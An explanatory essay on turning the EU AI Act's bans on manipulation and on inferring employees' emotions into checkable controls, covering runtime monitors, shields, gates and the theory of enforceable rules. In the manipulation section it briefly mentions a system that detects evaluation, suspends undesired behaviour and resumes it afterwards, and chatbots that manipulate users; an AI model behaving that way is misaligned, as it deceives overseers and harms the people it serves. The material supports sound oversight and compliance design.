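# Turning Bans on AI Behaviour into Controls That Can Be Checked

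## What would it mean to check a ban on AI behaviour?

Laws and company policies forbid AI systems from doing certain things, such as manipulating people or reading the emotions of employees. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains eight such bans, which have applied since February 2025. A court can apply a ban after the fact, with witnesses and argument, but an engineer building a system to obey it needs a condition that a program or an inspector can test. A computer science method called *runtime verification* can do part of this testing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines it as monitoring an execution against a specification while the system runs.

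Suppose a company with a telephone support line gives a general-purpose voice assistant access to recordings of staff calls and asks for a short summary of each. One summary reads: "Customer disputed the March invoice. Dana offered a credit. Dana sounded resentful." The assistant saves the text in Dana's personnel file, and her supervisor opens the file the next morning.

Using voice recognition to track call-centre employees' anger is a clear violation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding on courts, give it as an example, as does *Prohibited practices*, a list from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. But this company asked only for summaries. It did not set out to track anything, and it did not request the remark about resentment.

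*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, separates checks made before, during and after execution. In this case, a program could have inspected the assistant's settings before the first call to see whether it receives sound or only a transcript. During the run, it could have held the draft back when the word "resentful" appeared. Afterwards, it could have searched the saved summaries, though the supervisor may have read them by then.

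To make any of this precise, an engineer first writes down what happened as a list:

1. The company's instruction arrives: summarise today's support calls.
2. The assistant calls a tool that fetches the recording of Dana's call.
3. The tool returns the audio.
4. The assistant writes the summary, including "sounded resentful".
5. The assistant calls another tool, which saves the summary in Dana's personnel file.

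Each line is an *event*, and the whole sequence is a *trace*. A *predicate* is a statement about an event or a trace that is either true or false: "this event saves a text in Dana's personnel file", or "this text attributes an emotion to Dana". A *specification* combines predicates into a rule precise enough that a machine can apply it once it has their truth values. One candidate, for every event e and every person p, is:

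not (Saves(e, p) and Employee(p) and Emotion(e, p) and FromVoice(e, p))

In words, the specification forbids saving in an employee's file any text that attributes to that employee an emotion inferred from their voice. A *monitor* is a program that follows the trace as it grows and reports whether the specification is kept, broken or still undecided. The verdict is "undecided" through the first four events, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the run is not over. It becomes "broken" at event 5. If the run had ended after event 4, the verdict would have been "kept". An engineer can also place the monitor in front of the saving tool so that it can stop event 5 before it takes effect. A monitor used this way is called a *shield*.

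The specification is narrower than the ban, which covers the inference itself, even if no one files it. A stricter specification would drop the first predicate and fail the run at event 4. The monitor would work equally well with either specification, so whoever writes the rule has to choose between them.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies all these steps to a legal text. It writes four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, as predicates over a trace of messages, tool calls, consents and erasure requests. One rule requires consent for the same purpose before the system processes personal data, unless the purpose counts as a legitimate interest. In the paper's running example, a customer tells a shop's assistant that he agreed to marketing yesterday, and the assistant tries to send him a marketing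 email. The trace contains no consent event, so the monitor blocks the call and logs the verdict. A filter that examines one message at a time would have missed this, because nothing in the email itself is wrong.

Their monitor depends on a component that labels the kinds of personal data in each event. With perfect labels, none of their attack dialogues succeeded. When they kept the same rules but added errors to the labels at a rate of 10 per cent per category, up to 12 per cent of the attacks got through, and the false alarm rate was as high as 16 per cent. A monitor applies a specification correctly to whatever truth values it receives, and most of the difficulty with bans on AI behaviour is getting those values right.

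### Bans and controls

A *ban* names an outcome that nobody may bring about. A *control* is something built into a system or its surroundings, with a test that it can pass or fail. An engineer cannot directly test the ban "Do not infer employees' emotions from their voices", but can test the control "The assistant accepts transcripts and rejects audio" by sending the assistant a recording.

One real example is a setting in Teams, Microsoft's meeting software. *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024), from the website Office 365 for IT Pros, explained that Copilot, the built-in AI assistant, analysed participants' words to infer emotions and make evaluations. Microsoft gave administrators a setting to stop this. Microsoft's documentation describes it as off by default, and in Microsoft's programming interface it consisted of little more than the identifier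 of a user group and a true-or-false field. An auditor could test the setting by putting a test account in the group, setting the field to true, and asking Copilot which participant made the most positive contribution to the meeting. The setting would pass if Copilot politely declined to answer. *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (2026), from the same website, reports that in March 2026 Microsoft extended the refusals to all users and retired the interface for the setting.

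This control and the legal ban cover different behaviour. The control probably blocks a good deal that the law permits, because Copilot worked from words and the European Commission treats inference from written text as outside the ban. The test also covers only answers to questions about sentiment, so a pass is very little evidence about whether a summary will say someone "sounded resentful" when nobody asked about mood. Both kinds of gap are normal in a *proxy control*, which is a checkable rule that stands in for a ban nobody can check directly.

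### Where a control can sit

The company and its supplier could have intervened at many points before the supervisor opened the file.

| Place | A control for the support-line case |
|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model not to attribute emotions to people at work. |
| Product design | The product passes only transcripts to the model, and the summary form has fields for topic, outcome and follow-up. |
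| Input | A filter refuses requests such as "list the staff who sounded unhappy". |
| Output | A classifier reads each draft and holds back any that attributes an emotion to a speaker. |
| Tool calls | A checkpoint refuses to save call summaries in personnel files. |
| Stored data | Every summary made from audio carries a label, and the database withholds labelled texts from personnel staff. |
| Logs | A program searches the day's traces overnight and reports suspect runs. |
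| Human review | A reviewer reads the held-back drafts and decides which to release. |

Where a control sits determines what it can check. The survey *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) covers runtime controls for AI agents, meaning systems in which a model acts through tools. It identifies gateways between the agent and its tools, guardrails that screen the model's inputs and outputs, policy engines that decide whether a particular action may run, and monitoring programs outside the agent. Each can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. A gateway receives the full content of a tool request. A monitor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and the network, records nearly every action but none of the content. On the support line, it would record that the assistant wrote a file but not that the file contained the word "resentful".

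The output classifier receives Dana's sentence but may not receive the text's destination. The checkpoint on tool calls receives both, but it cannot detect whether the remark was based on the sound of her voice unless an earlier event left a label. Human review is hardly a control if the reviewer cannot stop a summary from going out. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission wants overseers with competence, training and authority.

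### Four kinds of check

The four predicates in the specification look alike on paper. Finding out whether each is true takes quite different work.

"Saves" needs only a *syntactic check*, which depends only on the form of an event, such as a tool name, a field or a data label. A program can check whether the saving tool's destination field contains "personnel file" and get the same answer every time.

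Whether a speaker is an "employee" is a *contextual fact*, a fact about the setting that the content does not reveal and someone must supply. The recording does not prove that Dana works for the company and the other speaker does not. The staff directory can settle it if somebody has connected the directory to the monitor. Kahani and colleagues treat consent the same way. Their system records it only from a proper opt-in or a consent register, never from a customer's claim to have given it. Sometimes only the supplier has the fact. UC Today, a trade publication, reported that Microsoft had not published whether a Copilot feature that detects urgent calls uses only the words or also the sound of the voice. The feature's legality in the EU depends on the answer, and UC Today advised companies to ask Microsoft.

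Deciding whether a sentence infers an emotion takes a *semantic judgment*, a decision that depends on what the content means. "Dana sounded resentful" is an easy case. "Dana's answers grew short" is harder, because it may describe her speech or hint at her mood. "Dana said she resented the new rota" names an emotion but only reports what she said. The European Commission similarly accepts detecting a raised voice but counts inferring an emotion from it as emotion recognition. A person or a model has to decide such cases, and a model that does so is a *model judge*.

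*Effect evidence* shows what a system causes in people, and it comes from comparing people exposed to the system with people who are not. None of the four predicates requires it, but the company might need it. The Commission tolerates emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results stay away from personnel managers and have no impact on the work relationship. Suppose the company says its summaries serve only to coach Dana. Even a complete trace of her case cannot show whether remarks like this one affect people's standing at work. That requires comparing many employees over months to see whether those with such remarks in their summaries get worse shifts or reviews than comparable colleagues without them.

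A design decision can change the kind of check a question needs. "FromVoice" is hard to check when the model receives both sound and words, because nothing records which of the two prompted the remark. If the product passes only transcripts to the model, the engineer can instead use a syntactic check on the trace to see whether any audio file reached the model. However, the assistant then loses the sound of the voice for every other task too.

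### Why a general-purpose system is harder

A regulator can do much of the work of checking a single-purpose product before anyone runs it. If a firm sells software that measures the mood of call-centre staff, the regulator can learn its purpose from the brochure. The European Commission describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve multiple purposes because it contains a general-purpose model. The assistant on the support line might equally serve a hospital, a language school or a novelist, so the regulator has no single intended purpose to inspect.

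The law takes some account of this. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that the provider, who puts such a system on the market, may not know where a deployer, who uses it at work, will apply its ability to read emotions. The provider can still exclude the prohibited use in its terms, give instructions, and act when it learns of misuse. More generally, the Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" against prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee, where feasible and proportionate. It is less clear how far the ban itself covers general-purpose products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers a system that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions, which is close to Dana's case.

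Whether the ban applies also depends on the setting. On the Commission's reading, it covers "sounded resentful" when the words describe Dana and are based on her voice, but not when they describe the customer on the same call. The words may be acceptable even about Dana in a private coaching session, and an exception for medical or safety reasons could apply in some other workplace. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell these situations apart, however well it processes English.

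The output is also free text. An engineer can delete an "anger score" field from a mood-tracking product, but the assistant can express the same judgement in any number of ways. A list of forbidden words would miss "her patience had clearly run out" and would block an accurate note that the customer was angry about a late delivery. The model also chooses which tools to use and what to disclose as it goes. Kahani and colleagues point out that one deployment can therefore comply with the law in one dialogue and break it in the next, with no change to the code, the prompt or the model. Tests before launch can cover only a sample of the possible dialogues.

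This splits the specification between two firms. The provider can build the classifier that evaluates "Emotion", and it knows whether the model receives sound. The deployer has the staff directory and knows why it wanted the summaries. Unless one firm passes its part to the other, no monitor has all four truth values, and the rule goes unchecked.

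## What exactly do the bans on manipulation and on reading emotions at work forbid?

An engineer chose the four predicates in the support-line specification, but anyone designing a control for a legal ban has to start from the conditions in the law. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act forbids certain kinds of manipulation, and Article 5(1)(f) forbids inferring emotions in workplaces and education. Each ban applies only if all its conditions are met.

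The most detailed reading of both bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has published a shorter guide to each ban, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker* (2025) on manipulation and *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025) on reading emotions. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the bans mean.

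Both bans have applied to old and new systems since 2 February 2025. The rules on fines have applied since 2 August 2025 and set a maximum of €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an overview from early 2026, reported no enforcement action up to then, so no case had yet tested the bans' disputed limits. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left the existing bans in force, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They also added two bans, including one on sexual deepfakes. Both new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

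### Manipulation

The Danish agency's example of a breach is a scam in which a chatbot poses as a teenager and texts more than a hundred people who are about the right age to have teenage children. The chatbot claims that it has to pay a small penalty charge at once. It attaches a forged notice with payment details, sends many emotional follow-ups, and adds that the bill was due the day before.

Article 5(1)(a) covers an AI system if all of these conditions hold. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. The Commission also requires a plausible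 causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques use stimuli too brief or faint to notice, such as an image that flashes up during a video or a voice masked by other sounds. Manipulative techniques aim to steer behaviour in ways that undermine free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. People may notice them and still be unable to resist. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The categories overlap, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen does not expect an investigator to establish which kind of technique a system used.

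The word "purposefully" is misleading, because no human needs to have intended the manipulation. The European Commission includes systems that learned to manipulate from their training data, or from training that rewards answers people rate highly. Its examples of deception include a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A chatbot's ordinary factual errors may also fall outside it, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

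An *objective* of distorting behaviour may be the provider's, the deployer's or, on the Commission's reading, the system's own. It seldom appears in the product's documentation. If there is no such objective, an *effect* is enough. The Commission accepts sufficient indication that the system is capable of producing this effect, but the Danish agency describes it as behaviour that the system has already distorted. On the Danish wording, a regulator who found a dangerous chatbot before anyone had followed its advice would apparently have to prove an objective.

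The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system itself may be influencing the decision. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen judges how far a system has impaired someone's ability to make such a decision by considering how intensively the system interacted with the person, what else influenced them, and how closely the technique is connected to the impairment. Its examples include flooding people with detailed falsehoods, rushing or threatening them, and cutting them off from other sources of information.

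The next condition is that the person would have decided differently without the system. The Danish agency compares the decision with the person's usual choices, preferences and attitudes, and requires proof on the balance of probabilities. The Commission borrows a looser test from consumer law, under which the technique need only be likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the target group. Authorities may use their own judgement about how people typically react rather than apply a statistical test, although the Commission has advised them to draw on behavioural research. If the average is a poor guide, for instance because the system tailors its messages to one person, they can examine that person's case.

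The scam's victims would clearly not have paid without the deception, because nobody knowingly pays a penalty charge that does not exist. It is much harder to tell what users would have done in one of the Commission's own examples, a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Some of those users might have done so anyway, and nobody could identify them from the chat logs alone.

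Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Its significance depends on severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected. The authorities seem to differ on small losses. The Commission wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant, whereas the Danish agency's examples of significant harm include many people each losing a small, inconvenient amount. That difference could decide the scam case, where each victim loses little. Both authorities accept likely harm as well as actual harm, but the Danish agency warns that likelihood is hard to prove and expects that a breach without actual harm will be difficult to establish in practice.

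The harm condition leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. The Commission's examples include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and a humanlike companion app that increases user engagement but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban also doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The Commission treats openly analysing customers' emotions to give them better support as persuasion, but secretly analysing them to find when customers will accept a higher price as manipulation.

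The provider's precautions also affect whether the ban applies. The Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. In the well-being example, the chatbot's capacity to distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the lack of such measures are together enough for a breach. A company with evidence that its safeguards work therefore has a stronger legal argument.

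Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies when a system uses any technique to exploit that vulnerability, with the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. It has no separate condition about impaired decision-making, because the Commission assumes that these people already have less capacity to protect themselves. Debt and temporary unemployment can count as a specific situation, but loneliness does not, since anyone can experience it. Exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

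When the manipulation and vulnerability bans might both apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. It applies the manipulation ban if the system would have worked on anyone, and the vulnerability ban if the system targeted a vulnerable group. The Danish agency gives priority to the vulnerability ban whenever significant harm has occurred and people with these vulnerabilities are involved.

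### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) forbids using AI systems to infer a person's emotions in the workplace or in educational institutions, and placing such systems on the market or putting them into service for that specific purpose. It makes an exception for medical or safety reasons.

An inference is a conclusion about what someone feels. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen illustrates this with a fictional product called Feelitify HR, which analyses employees' faces and voices in meetings to find those with low enthusiasm. If it only counted smiles, it would be outside the ban, like a tool that only detects raised voices. It breaches the ban when it treats a smile as a sign of enthusiasm. The Commission has ruled out avoiding the ban by calling the emotion an "attitude".

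Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, so "Dana sounded tired" is probably outside the ban. The Danish agency also counts a high pulse and muscle tension as physical states, but concedes that the line is hard to draw, since anger can raise the pulse. The Commission would forbid an employer to measure anxiety from stress levels unless the stress posed a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines. "Dana sounded worn out" could describe fatigue, an emotion or a mood. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that signs of pain or fatigue can look like emotions, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguishes emotion from mood.

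Whether the ban covers intentions is more disputed. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore doubts that the ban would stop an employer from using an employee's facial expressions to predict a resignation. The Commission's guidelines explicitly include intentions, and the law firm Freshfields takes this as confirmation that the ban covers them. The Dutch data protection authority takes the same view. A court might still disagree, because the Commission also writes that the high fines call for a narrow reading of the bans. It is safer for an engineer to treat "Dana sounded ready to resign" as a forbidden output.

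The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term either, so the Commission takes it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. Biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing relating to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as voice, face, posture or typing rhythm.

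This is why the ban covers inferring emotions from how someone types but not from written text. However, the Commission's example of text is a written article, whereas a transcript starts out as speech. The Danish agency also excludes written content, but it lists *sprogbrug*, the way a person uses language, as biometric data alongside tone of voice. An assistant that uses only transcripts is probably outside the ban, but neither authority discusses that case.

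The definition of biometric data is also disputed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, data count as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The Commission uses the AI Act's definition, which has no such requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the Act's preamble, this definition should be interpreted in the light of the one in data protection law. If a court agreed, a product that detected anger in a voice but could not identify the speaker might fall outside the ban.

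"Workplace" includes homes, vehicles, video calls and recruitment, and the ban also covers contractors, trainees and volunteers. Education includes admissions and continuing training. The ban applies to a language app that infers emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if someone uses it privately.

The phrase "a natural person" could include customers, since they are in a workplace too. But Digitaliseringsstyrelsen limits the protection to people in a subordinate position, because the ban addresses unequal power. The Commission also allows a call centre to track customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with it. If customers and staff are on the same recording, the guidelines support two different answers. For shop cameras that look for suspicious customers, the Commission wants assurance that no employees are tracked. It is more lenient about stadium security systems,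 which cannot entirely avoid analysing the guards. These systems are outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees, though the deployer must use safeguards and make sure staff suffer no adverse effects. A support call is more like the shop example if the software can separate the two speakers.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use means using a medical device with the European CE mark, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee, but not to look for burnout or monitor general well-being. The use must be strictly necessary, there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same purpose, and the data may not be used for any other purpose. Member States can forbid even medical uses at work.

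### The conditions and the checks they need

Neither authority sorts the conditions by kind of check, so the sorting below is an interpretation. Each entry describes what a check could contribute, and a dash means it would contribute little.

| Condition | Syntactic check | Contextual fact | Semantic judgment | Effect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation, 5(1)(a)** | | | | |
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | – | Who supplies the system and who uses it | – | – |
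| Subliminal technique | Duration of an image, volume of a sound | – | – | Whether people notice the stimulus |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Number and timing of messages | Whether the system's claims are true | Whether a message misleads or pressures | – |
| Objective of distorting behaviour | – | Design documents, instructions, business aims | What the instructions ask for | – |
| Effect of distorting behaviour (alternative to an objective) | – | – | – | How users behave compared with similar non-users |
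| Impaired ability to decide | – | Other information and influences | Whether the output hides options or risks | Whether users understand their options less well |
| Decision not otherwise taken | – | The person's usual choices and preferences | – | What similar people decide without the system |
| Significant harm, actual or likely | – | The person's health, means and vulnerability | – | Whether users suffer more harm than non-users |
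| Lack of appropriate precautions (Commission's reading) | Whether a safeguard was switched on | What the company could foresee and what it did | – | Whether the safeguard reduces harm |
| **Vulnerabilities, 5(1)(b)** | | | | |
| Placing on the market, putting into service or use | – | As for manipulation | – | – |
| Exploited vulnerability | – | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Whether the output makes use of it | – |
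| Distorted behaviour and significant harm | – | As for manipulation | As for manipulation | As for manipulation |
| **Emotions, 5(1)(f)** | | | | |
| Placing on the market, putting into service for this purpose, or use | – | Who supplies or uses the system, and for what | – | – |
| Inference of an emotion | Whether the output has an emotion field or score | – | Whether free text attributes an emotion | – |
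| Biometric data (Commission's reading) | Whether audio, video or typing rhythm reached the model | How the product processes them | – | – |
| Workplace or education | – | Whether the person is an employee, applicant or student | – | – |
| Medical or safety exception | Whether the data went anywhere else | Purpose, CE mark, expert opinion | – | Whether a less intrusive method would work |
| Personal training (tolerated by the Commission) | Whether results reached personnel managers | Purpose of the training | – | Whether results affect the work relationship |

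An investigator can assess all the main conditions of the emotion ban without studying effects on people. Evidence of those effects matters only for the exceptions. In the manipulation ban, such evidence bears on almost every condition after the technique, and a trace of one conversation does not contain it. Even with complete evidence, somebody has to decide how large an effect is enough to meet the words "materially", "appreciably" and "significant".

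### Who is responsible for a general-purpose system?

Article 5 does not mention general-purpose AI systems, but the European Commission states in paragraph 39 of its guidelines that the prohibitions "apply to any AI system", whether it has one intended purpose or many. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines address general-purpose systems rather than the models inside them, and that Article 5 can also cover AI agents because it targets practices. The Commission agrees, writing in its published FAQ that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities may require safeguards in an agent's design.

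Paragraph 40 divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Providers must not supply a system if it is "reasonably likely to behave" in a way that Article 5 forbids, or if customers are reasonably likely to use it directly that way. The word "behave" matters because a general-purpose chatbot might manipulate someone even if neither the provider nor the deployer asked it to. The Commission expects the provider of such a chatbot to take appropriate measures before launch, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user controls and clear information. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way, and the Commission expects them "not to bypass any safety guardrails" the provider has built.

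The balance is different for the ban on reading emotions at work. According to paragraph 41, where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, providers may have "limited possibilities to integrate other preventive and mitigating measures", so they rely mainly on instructions, human oversight and restrictions on use. They may have to monitor compliance with those restrictions, depending on how they supply the system and what information they have. A provider that runs the assistant on its own platform can detect more than one that sells a copy to install. Even so, its checks "should not amount to a general monitoring of the activities of the deployers".

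The ban on reading emotions at work applies to an employer that deploys a system even if its contract with the provider excludes that use, and "use" includes misuse that nobody could have foreseen. The deployer is normally the company, not the employee who operates the system under its control. A firm that builds an assistant for its own staff is both provider and deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot only for private purposes has no deployer duties under the Act, but the provider's duties remain.

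These rules only partly settle the Future of Privacy Forum's doubt about transcription tools that can also infer emotions. The Commission's education examples are fairly clear about functions that are in use. Software may track students' eyes during an exam, but the ban applies if the school also uses it to detect anxiety. Unused functions are harder to judge. The Commission suggests in a footnote that the capability to infer emotions can be enough for the ban to apply when a provider places a system on the market. But paragraph 41 allows the provider of a general-purpose system with that capability to exclude the prohibited use and instruct its customers accordingly.

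It is even less clear whether the ban applies to Dana's employer, which asked only for a summary but also received an inference about her emotions. The Commission's broad definition of "use" supports applying the ban, but its narrow approach to the bans as a whole and its leniency towards the stadium system support the opposite view. The employer's position is much weaker if it notices such remarks and continues to save them.

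## Which rules can a monitor enforce, in principle?

Much of the difficulty with the two bans is finding out whether their conditions are true. Even if a monitor always received the correct truth value for every predicate, there would still be rules it could not enforce. Computer scientists have studied which rules these are since the 1980s, mostly for operating systems and security software. Their results apply to any system whose runs an engineer can write down as traces.

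### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run finishes. A *property* is the set of such sequences that obey some rule.

A *safety property* forbids a "bad thing". If a run breaks the rule, the bad thing happens at some identifiable point and nothing that follows can repair it. In symbols, P is a safety property if

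for every run σ not in P, there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ is not in P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. "No emotion label enters the personnel file" is a rule of this kind. Once the assistant has saved "sounded resentful" in Dana's file, the run has broken the rule, and deleting the text the next day makes no difference. A company that wants deletion to count needs another rule, for instance that no label stays in the file for more than a day.

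A *liveness property* requires a "good thing" to happen eventually. However a run begins, it can still satisfy the property. Formally, every finite sequence α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response. "Every reported misuse is eventually corrected" has the same form. Suppose Dana reports the remark in January and the company has done nothing about it by December. The company has not broken the rule, since it could still correct the file next year.

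Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, call a run hopeless if it passes a point after which no continuation could be in P. The safety part consists of all runs that are not hopeless. The liveness part consists of the runs in P together with all the hopeless ones. This second set is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. Either some continuation is in P, or none is and every continuation is hopeless. A run in both parts is not hopeless, so it must be in P.

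The rule "a summary stays in draft until a reviewer approves it, and the reviewer does eventually approve it" has two parts. The safety part is that no summary leaves draft before approval, and the liveness part is that approval eventually comes. An engineer can assign the first part to a monitor and the second to whoever manages the reviewers.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to judge a run that is still going on. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, defines the monitor's verdicts by looking at every way the run could continue. The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The verdict is "true" if every continuation obeys the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. These correspond to "kept", "broken" and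 "undecided" on the support line.

Their worked example concerns a program that must not start new threads, which are parallel strands of execution, until it has finished initialising. A rule of the same shape for the assistant is "save nothing until a supervisor approves the settings", or

¬save U approve

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The monitor for this rule is a small automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state as it reads events.

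| State | Verdict | If "save" comes | If "approve" comes | If anything else comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Undecided | Go to Failed | Go to Cleared | Stay |
| Cleared | Kept | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Failed | Broken | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Two runs with the same four events in a different order get different verdicts:

| Step | First run | Verdict | Second run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
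| 1 | fetch recording | Undecided | fetch recording | Undecided |
| 2 | write summary | Undecided | write summary | Undecided |
| 3 | approve | Kept | save | Broken |
| 4 | save | Kept | approve | Broken |

The supervisor's approval in the second run comes too late to change the verdict. In both runs, the verdict is final after step 3, so the monitor could have stopped there.

"Until" in this logic also requires the approval to come eventually. If the supervisor never approves and the assistant never saves, the run therefore breaks the rule, but the monitor reports "undecided" forever.

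For a plain prohibition such as "no emotion label enters the personnel file", a monitor can't report "kept" while the assistant can still act. The support-line monitor could report "kept" after event 4 only because the run had ended. For "every reported misuse is eventually corrected", a monitor can report neither "kept" nor "broken" during a run, because any unfinished run could still go on to obey the rule or break it. Bauer and colleagues call a beginning *ugly* if no further events could ever produce a definite verdict, and they call a rule *monitorable* if it has no ugly beginnings. Every beginning is ugly under the correction rule, so its monitor would have a single state and always report "undecided".

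Rules like this are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of software specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 elsewhere in the paper) had only that one useless state. The other rules were all monitorable. The collection was not a sample of rules for AI systems, so the proportion is weak evidence about company policies, but it shows how easily an engineer can write a precise rule that no monitor can judge.

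An auditor should also be careful about reading a long series of "undecided" verdicts as a sign of compliance. With a safety property, a run that never gets the verdict "broken" has obeyed the rule. This is not true of all monitorable rules. Bauer and colleagues construct one that leaves the monitor undecided forever on two endless runs, although one run complies and the other does not.

### What a monitor can prevent

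Preventing a breach takes more than detecting it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the system will do next or might have done instead.

Schneider derives the limits of these monitors from that lack of information. The monitors can only enforce rules that can be checked on each run by itself. They must halt a run as soon as the part they have seen breaks the rule, even if a later step would have corrected the violation, because the run might end before that step. They must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce only safety properties.

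Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. One example enforces "no message after a file has been read" with two states. In the first state the system may do anything, but reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, where it rejects any attempt to send a message. This stops confidential files from leaking through messages, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but halts runs that the looser rule allows. For example, refusing every save to a personnel file would keep emotion labels out, but it would also block sick notes and pay rises.

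Several monitors together enforce all their rules at once, so an engineer can write one for each rule.

A more powerful kind of monitor can alter the run. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker modelled such monitors as *edit automata*, which can suppress an action, insert one, or hold one back and release it later. Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). The automaton holds each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both.

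Buffering works only when the action can wait. Ray studies gates, a kind of shield that can allow, block or replace an AI agent's tool calls. A gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment interferes with a run that might have been compliant. Buffering would suit the support line's written summaries, which can wait an hour for a reviewer, but an assistant that speaks to callers cannot hold its answers that long. Buffering would also fail if the confirmation were the bank's reply to the payment, because the bank cannot reply to a payment it has not received.

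To enforce a rule in the sense of Ray's main theorem, a gate must be *sound*, meaning that it never lets a violation through, and *transparent*, meaning that it never alters a compliant run. The theorem shows that a deterministic gate can do this if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which beginnings of a run are still good. (The theorem excludes rules that no run can obey.) A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets these conditions, because the gate only has to keep a running total for each recipient and day. Letting the gate replace actions does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

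The theorem assumes that the predicates are correct. If a fallible classifier decides whether an email contains personal data, the gate enforces the classifier's version of the rule.

### Events a monitor can only observe

A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. Schneider's example is availability. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" is not a safety property, but "nobody waits longer than the maximum waiting time" is. Similarly, "every reported misuse is corrected within 30 days" is a safety property because it is violated at a definite point, when the thirtieth day ends without a correction. A monitor can report the breach then.

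It may still be unable to prevent it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate *controllable* events, which a monitor can block, from events that are *only observable*. A clock tick is only observable, since no monitor can stop time. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units.

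Both rules are safety properties, but a halting monitor can enforce only the login rule. After a failed login, it counts the ticks and blocks every login until enough time has passed. Under the delivery rule, the trace "request, tick, tick, tick" is still compliant because the delivery could come next. A fourth tick would break the rule, but the monitor cannot block ticks. Halting the system earlier would cut off runs in which the delivery was about to arrive.

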